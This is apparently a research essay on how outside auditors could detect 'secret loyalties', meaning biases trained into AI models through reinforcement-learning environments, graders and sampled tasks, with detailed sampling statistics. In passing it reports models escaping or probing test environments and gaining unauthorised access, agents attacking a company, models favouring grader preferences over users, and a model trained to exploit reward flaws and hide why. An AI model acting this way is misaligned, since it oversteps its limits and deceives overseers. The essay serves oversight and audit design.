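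Evidence about people is more useful. It is suspicious if a fault returns after someone has repaired it, if a change affects only A's tasks, or if someone with ties to A has dismissed a warning. These signs can still mislead. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about environments as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. From outside, that would look much like someone protecting a bias.

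A bias can also begin by accident and then be kept on purpose. A developer might discover that its model has accidentally learned to favour the developer's own products, and decide to leave the bias in place and tell no one. It seems reasonable to treat this as a secret loyalty from the date of that decision, although only the developer's internal messages would show that the decision had been made.

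An auditor can report a bias without settling whether it was deliberate. From the tasks and scores, the auditor can work out which party gains, by how much, and whose tasks are responsible. The developer should fix the bias whatever its cause. Intent matters when deciding what happens to the people involved and whether to search the rest of their work.

### What developers check now

Anthropic's August 2026 post describes the most detailed controls. The company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the test environment. Most training has resumed, but some high-risk environments remain paused until someone reviews them manually. During the April freeze, the company had already introduced a specification that every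 environment and reward must meet, and it required repaired environments to pass a new review before returning to training.

The post doesn't mention loyalty. Its checks cover cheating, broken tasks and escapes, so a well-built task that always favours A would pass all of them. But the checks could be adapted fairly easily. A developer that already re-certifies its environments could add an identity swap to the test, and a reward specification could require that the score not depend on which company is which. Checking environments before training also looks more valuable now that Anthropic has conceded, in a follow-up on the incidents, that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

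OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) makes the broader proposal that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for AI agents and people to review training datasets, for graders that penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and for tamper-proof records of what agents did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage of development to the next.

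Neither the newspaper's account nor the blogger thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists a check on whom the tasks favour. The dataset reviews might catch a crudely biased grader, but only if someone had told the reviewers to look for one. The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, are about isolating models from the internet and from each other. Isolation limits what a model can reach during training but doesn't affect what a grader rewards.

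The outline includes approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. This would make it harder for an engineer to make a change unnoticed, but it offers much less protection against the leaders themselves, whom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about most. The blogger would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. That looks like a clear improvement for preventing secret loyalties.

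Outsiders have also begun to see some of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four independent assessors, who may get source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. One of them, Apollo Research, is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes four claims that Apollo will assess, the first of which is that training did not incentivise subversion.

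Of these controls, that one comes closest to addressing loyalty, because the assessors look for hidden aims in a model and for their source in its training. But they use the developer's intentions as the standard. A model that secretly served an outside supplier would clearly violate those intentions. If an executive had planted the loyalty, the model would be doing what someone at the developer intended, and the assessors would first have to decide whose intentions count.

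## What records does an auditor need to see?

If an outside auditor asks what a model trained on and receives a list of environments, the list may not show whether the training favored one party. Suppose one line reads "Marketplace claims desk, 200 tasks, scored on the final decision". The same line could describe a fair batch of disputes in which supplier A deserves to win half the time, a batch in which A deserves to win 180 of the 200, or an evenly split batch from which training draws A's wins nine times as often as its losses. It could also describe a batch with a fair split and fair sampling, but with a bug in the claims software that sometimes stops it from saving a decision against A, so that correct rulings against A earn less reward on average.

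To tell these batches apart, an auditor needs eight kinds of record.

| Record | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Task text and starting states | Which parties appear, what the documents prove, and so who ought to win |
| Grader code and rubrics | What earns a score, including for behaviour that no attempt has shown yet |
| Instructions to simulated users | What a user wanted and would have objected to, beyond what they happened to say |
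| The simulated world, in working order | Whether the tools and websites work equally well for every party |
| Sampling weights | How often the developer meant training to draw each task |
| Tasks that filters removed | Which conflict tasks the model always failed, and how |
| Dated versions | What each task and grader looked like when the model trained on it |
| Rollouts with their scores | What the model did and what it earned |

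The simulated world is the easiest of these to overlook, because neither the task text nor the grader would reveal the bug in the claims software. To find it, an auditor would have to run the environment and rule both for and against a claim. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, a study of simpler agents, found that changing how a simulator behaves can implant hidden behaviour without changing the rewards.

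An auditor needs to see the rubrics used to grade a model, because training can teach the model to put the grader's preferences above anyone's instructions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found this. As reinforcement learning progressed, models increasingly favoured what the grader preferred over what users asked for or what OpenAI's leaders had said they wanted. A company's published policy is therefore a poor substitute for its rubrics. Where a language model does the grading, the auditor also needs the scores, in case that model has preferences of its own.

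An auditor needs to see earlier versions of the environments because developers repair them. An auditor who arrived at Anthropic after its April freeze and saw only the repaired files would be reading tasks that earlier models had never trained on.

*we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from Apollo Research, calls for one more record, a log of what the developer noticed during the run and how it responded. Suppose staff see the model favouring A and add examples in which it sounds impartial. Each step would be reasonable, but repeating the cycle could train the model to hide the preference instead of dropping it. An auditor who saw only the tasks wouldn't know why staff had added the examples.

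### How much of the training a batch supplies

A batch with 2 per cent of the tasks can supply 10 per cent of the effective training if those tasks are used more often and the model's attempts at them vary more in score.

Call this second figure the batch's training weight. For each group of attempts at a task, add up the sizes of the advantages, ignoring the plus and minus signs, and call the total *S*. Then

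training weight = (sum of *S* over the batch's groups) / (sum of *S* over all groups in the run)

Suppose a suite has 10,000 tasks, 200 of them from the claims desk. The run contains 20,000 groups of sixteen attempts, and 1,000 of those groups are from the claims desk. The claims desk therefore accounts for 2 per cent of the tasks but 5 per cent of the groups. In each of its groups, eight attempts succeed and eight fail. If the developer only subtracts the group's mean score, every advantage is +0.5 or −0.5, so *S* is 8.

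Half of the other 19,000 groups are all successes or all failures, so they add nothing. In the remaining 9,500, six attempts in sixteen succeed, which makes *S* 7.5. The training weight of the claims desk is therefore

(1,000 × 8) / (1,000 × 8 + 9,500 × 7.5) ≈ 0.10

Dividing by the standard deviation as well, as some developers do, gives almost the same answer, 9.8 per cent.

For the calculation, an auditor needs only a log of each task's identity and version, the score of every attempt, and which attempts were used to update the model. Sampling weights can't replace that log, because they show how often the developer intended to use each task but omit how much the scores varied.

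Training weight doesn't measure which way the batch pushed the model. To find the direction, an auditor can add up the advantages of only those attempts that helped A, this time keeping the signs. A positive total means that training on balance strengthened decisions in A's favour. This doesn't prove bias, since A may have deserved to win, but it helps the auditor choose which batches to examine. The auditor needs the rollouts themselves to calculate this sum, because the scores don't record whom an attempt helped.

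Both figures are approximations, because long attempts may count for more than short ones and many developers clip their updates, capping how far one step can move the model. The Apollo post says that making good use of rollouts requires knowing settings such as the group size, the batch size, and whether the developer discards bad attempts or gives them low scores. An auditor who assumes the wrong rule could badly misjudge a batch.

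### Searching with and without the training data

The best-known evidence that training data help auditors comes from an exercise in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, which are models that score answers during training. They invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as scoring any recipe higher if it included chocolate, and taught Claude about them with model-written documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and never to admit why, and it also exploited the other five.

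Four teams who didn't know any of this tried to work out what was wrong. The three that had a representative sample of the training data found the answer, and the fourth, which had no data, failed. In the quickest team, one researcher took 90 minutes to find the documents describing the flaws. These documents were a very small part of the data, but anyone who found them could read the list of flaws.

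Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. The teams' access to the model also varied, so the data may not explain the whole difference in their results. Environments would also be harder to audit this way. The revealing documents described the hidden objective almost openly, and a plain search for text about AI systems with worrying behaviour found them. A hundred honest disputes that A mostly wins contain no such document, and a search for text about A's interests would return only ordinary disputes.

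The exercise included a small version of this difficulty, since searching the data with one of the model's chocolate-laced recipes found only more recipes. The researchers got further by looking inside the model, where features linked to the reward-model flaws were active while it wrote the recipe. By switching those features on and off, they showed that these caused the model to add chocolate. If training on environments leaves a similar trace, this method could help connect a model's odd choice of supplier to the data behind it, but nobody seems to have tried it.

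Auditors can only search records that somebody kept. Tom Davidson of Forethought describes three levels of protection against secret loyalties, which he calls Plans A, B and C. In all three, the company audits the finished model. Plan B also prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for another, and Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all training data. He suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C. At that level, even an auditor who checked every task might have examined a different model from the one customers use.

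An auditor who moves from Plan A to Plan B loses more than a search. If they find that a model favours A, they can no longer trace the cause to a grader, a supplier or a set of examples, so the next model may learn to do the same. If they find nothing, they can't check further by counting A's wins. Davidson suggests compensating by letting defenders in experiments test for the specific hidden goal. That might not be enough for a narrow loyalty, since even when Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew exactly what to look for, most replies revealed nothing to them. Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end.

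Incomplete tracking may be little better than none. If an insider can add tasks without leaving a record, an auditor who finds only fair disputes in the archive learns nothing about the ones outside it. Davidson recommends particular care with data created partway through training. In reinforcement learning, that includes every rollout, so the developer would have to record rollouts during the run. It can't reconstruct them later from the task files, because the model that produced them has since changed.

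### Secrecy, suppliers and sheer volume

Developers have an obvious reason to refuse access to these records. Their environments and graders help distinguish their models from their rivals', and the people best qualified to audit one company may later work for another. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

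The Apollo post distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that fit in a sentence. Rollouts are mostly the first kind, so an auditor can study them on the developer's machines, with a limit on how much data can leave. The training settings and the sources of the tasks are harder to protect because an auditor can remember them, so the usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement.

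The post also proposes starting with less sensitive material. A developer could share an old training run, or only the data from between two checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that behave very differently. The data between checkpoints would suit a loyalty audit if A's share of the model's orders jumped between the two, but it would not reveal a preference that grew slowly over the whole run. Alternatively, the auditor could send the developer a grading prompt and get back only the scores. For a suspected loyalty, the auditor could instead send a program that totals the training weight and win rate of every company in the suite. The developer would not have to share any tasks, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer ran the program on all the data.

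If the suspect is inside the developer, the auditor may also want to hide which company the questions are about. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a similar pilot for testing finished models in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts.

A task's grader may be its supplier's trade secret as well as the developer's. Supplier contracts are private, so it is unclear how often they forbid showing tasks to a third party. Secrecy is a weaker objection for tasks sold without exclusivity, because rival developers may already have them. A developer could require audit rights in contracts for new tasks. For tasks it has already bought, letting the auditor review them on site without taking copies seems a reasonable compromise.

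Better contracts can't remove the objection that there are too many rollouts to read. Zarov and colleagues trained on 30,509 tasks, with sixteen rollouts each time a task came up, which makes 488,144 rollouts even if each task came up only once. At five minutes per rollout, one person would need more than twenty years of full-time work to read them all.

Reviewers have already run into this. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI for six days in total. As Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or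 missing key details. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

However, much of a loyalty audit only requires counting. If the records identify the parties and the outcome, a database query can calculate the training weights and each company's win rate across half a million rollouts without anyone having to judge them individually. People can then concentrate on the tasks that look odd and a sample of the others.

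### What outside evaluators can see in late 2026

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such testing gave them none of the eight records. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Anthropic's version as access comparable to an employee's, in which evaluators can observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

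Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October the company gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, along with company hardware and office space. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. None of the eight records depends on the architecture, but an auditor could need customer data if a developer built tasks from customers' sessions.

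Anthropic can require METR to redact narrow categories of information but can't veto publication. It also accepts that evaluators need to know how a model was trained, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR therefore seems well placed to ask for environments and graders, although neither news report says whether it has seen any. Anthropic's other evaluators get much less. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

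OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors are narrower and vary by assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's six staff have the most relevant access. Over four months they are to receive code, datasets, intermediate checkpoints, and reinforcement-learning results with rewards and any available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by thezvi, also include records of the company's interventions in training. This access could cover much of what a loyalty audit needs. But it extends only to agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its intellectual property. It is unclear whether "datasets" includes the instructions to simulated users and the tasks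 that filters removed.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers rollouts, checkpoints and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. These records are a good basis for estimating training weights if the rollouts come with scores and task identities, but they wouldn't help with a bias the model acquired in a smaller run.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks on site from early December to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. It will see many transcripts from training runs, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on any request for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are best placed to pass a loyalty on to their successors. But it can give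 its full findings to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would help if the person under suspicion is an executive.

Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can freely interview only staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI says that assessors may ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The restrictions would do little to hinder an audit of the tasks and scores, but they would make it much harder to learn whether somebody planted a bias or knowingly left it in place.

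All of this access is voluntary, but Illinois will soon require some outside auditing. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and from 1 January 2028 it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, as MINT Research reports. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing and endorsed the bill, argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish. But compliance auditors check whether a company has met its obligations, so they may have no reason to examine a grader unless one of those obligations concerns what the grader rewards.

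## How many tasks must an auditor sample?

The number of tasks an auditor must read depends on the kind of bias they are looking for. A rigged grader, like the one that rewarded only desk lamps from supplier A, is obvious when read, so the auditor needs a sample large enough to include at least one. In the hundred disputes that A mostly won, each task was sound and the bias showed only in the pattern of wins, so the auditor has to count who wins over enough disputes to rule out luck.

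Nuclear inspectors have the same two problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares the declared and measured amounts of material in each item it samples, and investigates any large difference. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* analyses the benefit of also testing the combined difference across a group of items, which better reveals small falsifications spread over many items.

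### Finding one biased task

Suppose that a share *p* of the tasks in a suite is biased and the auditor picks tasks at random. Each pick misses the biased tasks with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* picks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This assumes that the auditor puts each task back after reading it and might draw it again. A real auditor would set it aside. If the suite has *N* tasks and *b* of them are biased, the first pick misses with probability (*N* − *b*)/*N*. That leaves one sound task fewer, so the next pick misses with probability (*N* − *b* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The chance of a hit becomes

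1 − [(*N* − *b*)/*N* × (*N* − *b* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *b* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

Auditors call this approach discovery sampling. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, derived a shortcut for election officials with only a pocket calculator. To find at least one of *b* bad items with probability *c*, it is enough to check

*n* = (*N* − (*b* − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*b*))

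rounded up. They proved that this is never too few, and that it is at most three too many for any *c* up to 99.75 per cent. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) tabulates exact figures for inspectors who look for pests in shipments of plants, and the arithmetic is the same for tasks. These are the figures for a suite of 5,000, with a last row worked out from the formula.

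| Biased tasks among 5,000 | Tasks to read for a 95% chance of a hit | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 147 | 223 |
| 25 | 564 | 840 |
| 5 | 2,253 | 3,009 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 4,950 |

An auditor who wants to be confident of catching a single biased task has to read nearly the whole suite. But one task in 5,000 may be too few to teach a model anything, so the auditor has to decide how many biased tasks would be enough to affect the model. For elections, Aslam and colleagues describe a method that uses the winner's margin to calculate how many precincts a cheat would have had to corrupt to produce that margin. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA starts from the number of defective items that would yield a significant quantity of nuclear material.

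Nobody knows what share of the tasks must be biased to train a loyalty into a model. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which 2 per cent of simulated users were enough to teach a model to treat those users badly. If a loyalty also took 2 per cent of the tasks, reading 147 of them would be enough. But Guo, Shi and colleagues planted a backdoor with a smaller share, and neither experiment involved a loyalty. An auditor who reports a clean sample should therefore state how many biased tasks they assumed.

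The size of the suite matters much less than people tend to expect if the biased share stays the same. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on over 100,000 coding tasks. In a suite of 100,000, finding a biased share of 0.5 per cent takes 596 readings, only 32 more than in a suite of 5,000. If the larger suite still has only 25 biased tasks, the auditor has to read about 11,300.

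A rule such as "check 1 per cent of everything" therefore works poorly. In the suite of 5,000, an auditor following it would read 50 tasks and have only a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 25 biased tasks. In a suite of 100,000 with the same biased share, the auditor would read 1,000 tasks and have a chance above 99 per cent. Aslam and colleagues make the same criticism of states such as California that fixed a percentage for checking votes.

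### When the reviewer misses it

All these figures assume that a reviewer who reads a biased task will recognise it. The American standard on audit sampling, PCAOB's *AS 2315* (the PCAOB regulates the auditors of US public companies), warns that auditors can examine every item and still overlook an error. If a reviewer recognises a biased task with probability φ, each random pick leads to a discovery with probability φ*p*, and the chance of at least one discovery is

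1 − (1 − φ*p*)ⁿ

If 0.5 per cent of the tasks in a suite are biased and the reviewer recognises only 30 per cent of the biased tasks they read, the auditor needs 1,996 readings for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. By the same formula, a perfect reviewer would need 598. The International Plant Protection Convention gives sample sizes of 748 for inspectors who recognise 80 per cent of infested items and 1,197 for those who recognise half.

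The formula allows repeat readings and treats each as an independent chance to spot a bias. If the reviewer reads each task at most once, about 1,880 readings are enough in the suite of 5,000. With only five biased tasks, however, reading the whole suite once gives only an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of spotting any bias. The formula then gives 9,985 readings, about two per task, and even that is optimistic because a reviewer who misses a bias once will probably miss it again.

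Helping reviewers recognise more biased tasks may therefore be a better use of money than enlarging the sample. In the first example, a reviewer who recognised 60 per cent of biased tasks instead of 30 would need only 998 readings. The 30 per cent figure is only an illustration, and how well reviewers can recognise biased tasks is a separate problem.

An auditor who finds no biased tasks in a random sample can still put an upper limit on their share of the suite. Aslam and colleagues explain the "Rule of Three": a random sample large enough to contain three bad items on average has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. An auditor who reads 300 tasks and finds none biased can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the suite is biased. If the reviewer recognises only 30 per cent of biased tasks, the limit rises to about 3.3 per cent.

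*Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that auditors can sample fewer items if they use what they already know about an inventory, since most inventories they inspect comply with the rules. Loyalty auditors have less reason for such confidence. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its environments during its April freeze, and an auditor who suspects that someone deliberately planted tasks can't assume that the suite is probably fine.

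### Detecting a lean across many tasks

To find a lean towards A, the auditor counts the tasks in which A's interests conflict with another party's and checks which of them wins under the grader's rule. Suppose A ought to win half of these. If A actually wins a share *q* of them, the number of tasks needed to detect the difference is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ × 0.5 + *z*₂ × √(*q*(1 − *q*)))² / (*q* − 0.5)²

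The value of *z*₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. At 1.96, a fair suite sets off the alarm one time in twenty, counting leans in either direction. The value of *z*₂ sets the chance of catching a real lean, known as the power of the test, and 0.84 gives 80 per cent. For a party that wins 60 per cent of its disputes,

*n* = (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.01 ≈ 194

An auditor must sample far more tasks to detect a smaller lean. A dozen are enough when one party wins 90 per cent of the time, as A did in the hundred disputes, but detecting a 55 per cent win rate takes about 783.

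An auditor who tests more parties will get more false alarms. If 500 parties all receive fair treatment, a test at the 5 per cent level will still flag about 25 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5 per cent. The table shows how many tasks the auditor then needs per party to detect a 60 per cent share with 80 per cent power.

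| Parties tested | False-alarm rate for each test | Tasks needed for each party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 194 |
| 25 | 0.2% | 384 |
| 500 | 0.01% | 556 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025% | 635 |

Testing 2,000 parties instead of one requires only slightly more than three times as many tasks for each party. The larger problem is that the suite may not contain enough tasks. If the auditor tests 500 parties with 556 tasks each, the parties must appear 278,000 times in total, which takes 139,000 disputes if every dispute is between two parties on the list. That is more than four times as many tasks as Zarov and colleagues trained on in total.

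Reading more tasks won't solve this, because a database query can already count every verdict in the suite. A company that appears in 50 disputes provides only 50 data points, so a test of that company alone has 80 per cent power only if its share of wins is about 69 per cent or more. Correcting for 500 companies raises that threshold to about 82 per cent. An auditor will usually miss a moderate lean towards a rarely mentioned company. Such a lean may also teach the model less, though nobody has measured how much less.

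Skipping the correction at first may be reasonable. The PCAOB treats a false alarm mainly as wasted effort, because further checks would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion, whereas a missed error makes the audit ineffective. An auditor could run all 500 tests at 5 per cent, accept flagging about 25 innocent parties, and read the flagged parties' tasks closely. The correction matters when the auditor wants to report a lean based only on the count.

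Tasks with a common origin also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. WebArena, a public benchmark for web-browsing agents, has 812 tasks made from 241 templates, or about 3.4 per template, according to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026). If all the tasks from a given template favour the same party, the auditor has only 241 independent observations and needs 194 templates, or about 650 tasks, to detect a 60 per cent lean. If tasks from the same template are less alike, the number of tasks needed falls towards 194.

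This problem is likely to grow as automated generation gets cheaper. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes producing 3,300 environments for a few cents each by first solving a mathematical model and then having a language model build a scenario around it. If such a generator were biased, an auditor could easily find an example, but would be far too sure of the result if they counted each environment as independent evidence.

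### Which principals belong on the list?

Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in hostile states, officials in the United States and allied governments who might misuse a loyal model, and the heads of AI companies. He adds perhaps 500 to 2,000 low-priority principals if everyone at those companies with access to the training systems is included. By the table above, an auditor needs 384 relevant tasks per candidate for a list of 25 and 635 per candidate for a list of 2,000, so auditing the longer list is feasible in principle.

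But Banerjee made his list with coups in mind, and it fits a suite of office tasks badly. An engineer at an AI company will hardly ever appear as a party to a furniture dispute, so the auditor would have almost nothing to count. For a government minister, the auditor could count tasks that involve the ministry, the governing party or state-owned firms, though a loyalty to the minister might not extend to all of these. The list also leaves out ordinary companies such as supplier A, which would profit if purchasing agents favoured them.

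An auditor therefore needs a second list, drawn from the suite itself, which could include every party with at least, say, 50 relevant tasks. The auditor shouldn't choose parties by win rate, because anyone who scans 500 win rates and tests only the most lopsided has in effect run 500 tests and has to correct for all of them. Subsidiaries and product names should be counted under their parent company, since a bias towards a conglomerate could otherwise go unnoticed when split across a dozen small counts.

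### Why expect an even split?

The formula assumes, often without good reason, that A should win half its disputes. For example, customers may complain mostly when they have a strong case. If A should win 55 per cent of disputes but wins 60, the auditor needs about 770 tasks to detect the difference, about four times as many as for a 10-point lean.

The even split is easiest to justify if the developer assigned the parties' names at random after writing each task. A's goods or conduct then can't explain a lean, which leaves chance, a faulty draw, or a later edit. The auditor can rely on the random assignment only if the developer kept a record of it.

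Without randomisation, the auditor can compare A with its competitors. For tests of a finished model's behaviour, Forethought proposes matched controls, meaning similar parties that the model has no reason to treat differently. The same idea works for tasks, so other furniture suppliers accused of short deliveries are a better comparison for A than all the other parties in the suite. This comparison needs a larger sample because chance affects both counts. Telling A's 60 per cent apart from a competitor's 50 per cent takes about 388 disputes for each company, instead of 194 for A alone.

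Records of real disputes are a third possible standard, though they contain any bias the real arbitrators had. A developer may also have good reason to train on a different mixture of complaints from the one in the records, such as one with more of the rare cases that a model finds hard.

### Which tasks to read

A simple random sample gives every task the same chance of selection, so the figures for finding one biased task apply directly. It is a good default when the auditor has no idea where a bias might be. However, it does not account for how much each task contributed to training, and most of the tasks the auditor reads will be ones where favouritism is barely possible, such as fixing a bug in a sorting program.

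The auditor must also pick individual tasks rather than whole environments. Suppose the suite of 5,000 consists of 200 environments with 25 tasks each, and all 25 biased tasks are in one of them. Reading 23 complete environments means reading 575 tasks, slightly more than the 564 in the table, but the chance that they include the biased tasks is only 11.5 per cent. Reading whole environments is tempting because a reviewer who has learned how one mock office works can get through its tasks quickly.

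Stratified sampling divides the suite into groups and takes some tasks from each. The International Plant Protection Convention recommends it wherever feasible and expects it to improve detection almost always. The obvious ways to group training tasks are by supplier and by kind of work. If 50 suppliers wrote 100 tasks each and one of them wrote all 25 biased tasks, reading ten from every supplier (500 in total) gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one biased task. An unstratified sample of 500 gives 93 per cent, so the gain in this case is small.

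Stratifying helps more when the auditor has reason to suspect particular groups. An auditor who samples ten tasks from each of the five suppliers that provide all the tasks about some company's disputes has to read only 50 tasks. But grouping by supplier won't isolate a fault that affects every supplier's tasks, such as a judge model that is biased towards A. The auditor would have to group the tasks by grader to isolate that.

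Financial auditors use monetary-unit sampling when items differ in importance. They sample individual dollars rather than invoices. The auditor lines up all the dollars in an account, starts at a random point and picks, say, every ten-thousandth. A $5,000 invoice then has an even chance of selection, a $500 invoice has one chance in twenty, and anything of $10,000 or more is certain to be picked. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who presented his results in 1963. He wanted a way to state a sensible limit on the error when a sample contained no errors, because one of the standard estimates then gives a margin of error of zero.

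In a loyalty audit, training weight can replace dollars. The claims desk in the earlier example supplied 2 per cent of a suite's 10,000 tasks but about 10 per cent of the effective training. Suppose 25 of its 200 tasks are biased and carry a proportionate share of its weight. They make up 0.25 per cent of the suite but about 1.25 per cent of the training. To have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one biased task, the auditor needs about 1,200 picks if every task is equally likely to be picked, but about 240 if the chance is proportional to weight. A clean weighted sample is also more useful because it lets the auditor put an upper limit on the share of the training that was biased, rather than the share of the files.

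In accounting, the larger items also tend to contain more of the errors. The National Academies cite a study of 55 sets of customer accounts in which the median error rate was 2.4 per cent of items but 4.0 per cent of dollars. The sets were chosen because they had many errors. Nobody knows whether biased tasks would tend to have a high training weight.

Monetary-unit sampling never selects an item recorded at zero, so accountants examine such items separately. Auditors of training tasks should do the same, because the honest conflict tasks that a model always fails have no training weight. The method also assumes that any errors overstate the recorded amounts, so it is poor at finding an asset recorded at a fraction of its value. Similarly, it will probably miss a task whose weight the training log understates.

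If the auditor suspects a particular party, searching for its name takes the least reading. Suppose party A is named in 100 of the suite's 5,000 tasks, and five of those are biased. The auditor can find all 100 with a search and read them, whereas a random sample would have to include 2,253 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. But a search can't find a party that nobody thought to look for, or one that a task describes without naming. It would also have found almost nothing in the training data that Parikh searched for brand names. And a search supports no claim about the rest of the suite, just as the International Plant Protection Convention's standard rules out estimating an overall infestation rate from a targeted sample.

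These plans work best together. An auditor could search for the 25 high-priority principals, sample the rest by training weight with a minimum number from every supplier, and keep some readings for tasks with no weight. None of the plans would reveal a kind of task that the suite lacks. PCAOB similarly warns that sampling recorded items can't uncover items missing from the records. It tells auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items, which here would be customers' requests.

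### Who draws the sample?

The probabilities above hold only if the auditor reads a random sample of tasks. If the developer chooses the tasks, the auditor sees only what the developer wants to show. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, found that an unfair decision-maker can publish a fair-looking selection of its decisions that is very hard to tell from an honest one. An auditor can't correct for biased selection by studying 564 hand-picked tasks more carefully.

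Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, requires financial auditors to select the sample items themselves, in a way that gives every unit a chance of selection. A loyalty audit could follow the same rule. The developer would first give the auditor a complete, numbered list of tasks with their training weights. The auditor would then draw random numbers, and the developer would supply the corresponding tasks. The list has to come first because a developer who knew the numbers in advance could arrange the list around them.

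The auditor also has to check that the task list is complete. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) points out that if auditors can't sample randomly from the population of interest, their conclusions apply only to the population they did sample. Here the population of interest is everything the model trained on. One test is to pick rollouts at random from the training log and look for their tasks on the list. If a rollout's task isn't there, the list is incomplete, but this test fails if an insider can also keep rollouts out of the log.

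Some of the selected tasks may be unavailable. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions audits in which companies repeatedly delayed promised data or never provided it. For missing documents, the PCAOB sensibly requires auditors to consider whether their conclusion would change if all the missing items were wrong, and to look for other evidence if it would. In a search for one biased task, a single missing task is enough to change the conclusion. If the auditor replaced it with another random pick, the developer could hide a bad task by making its file unavailable.

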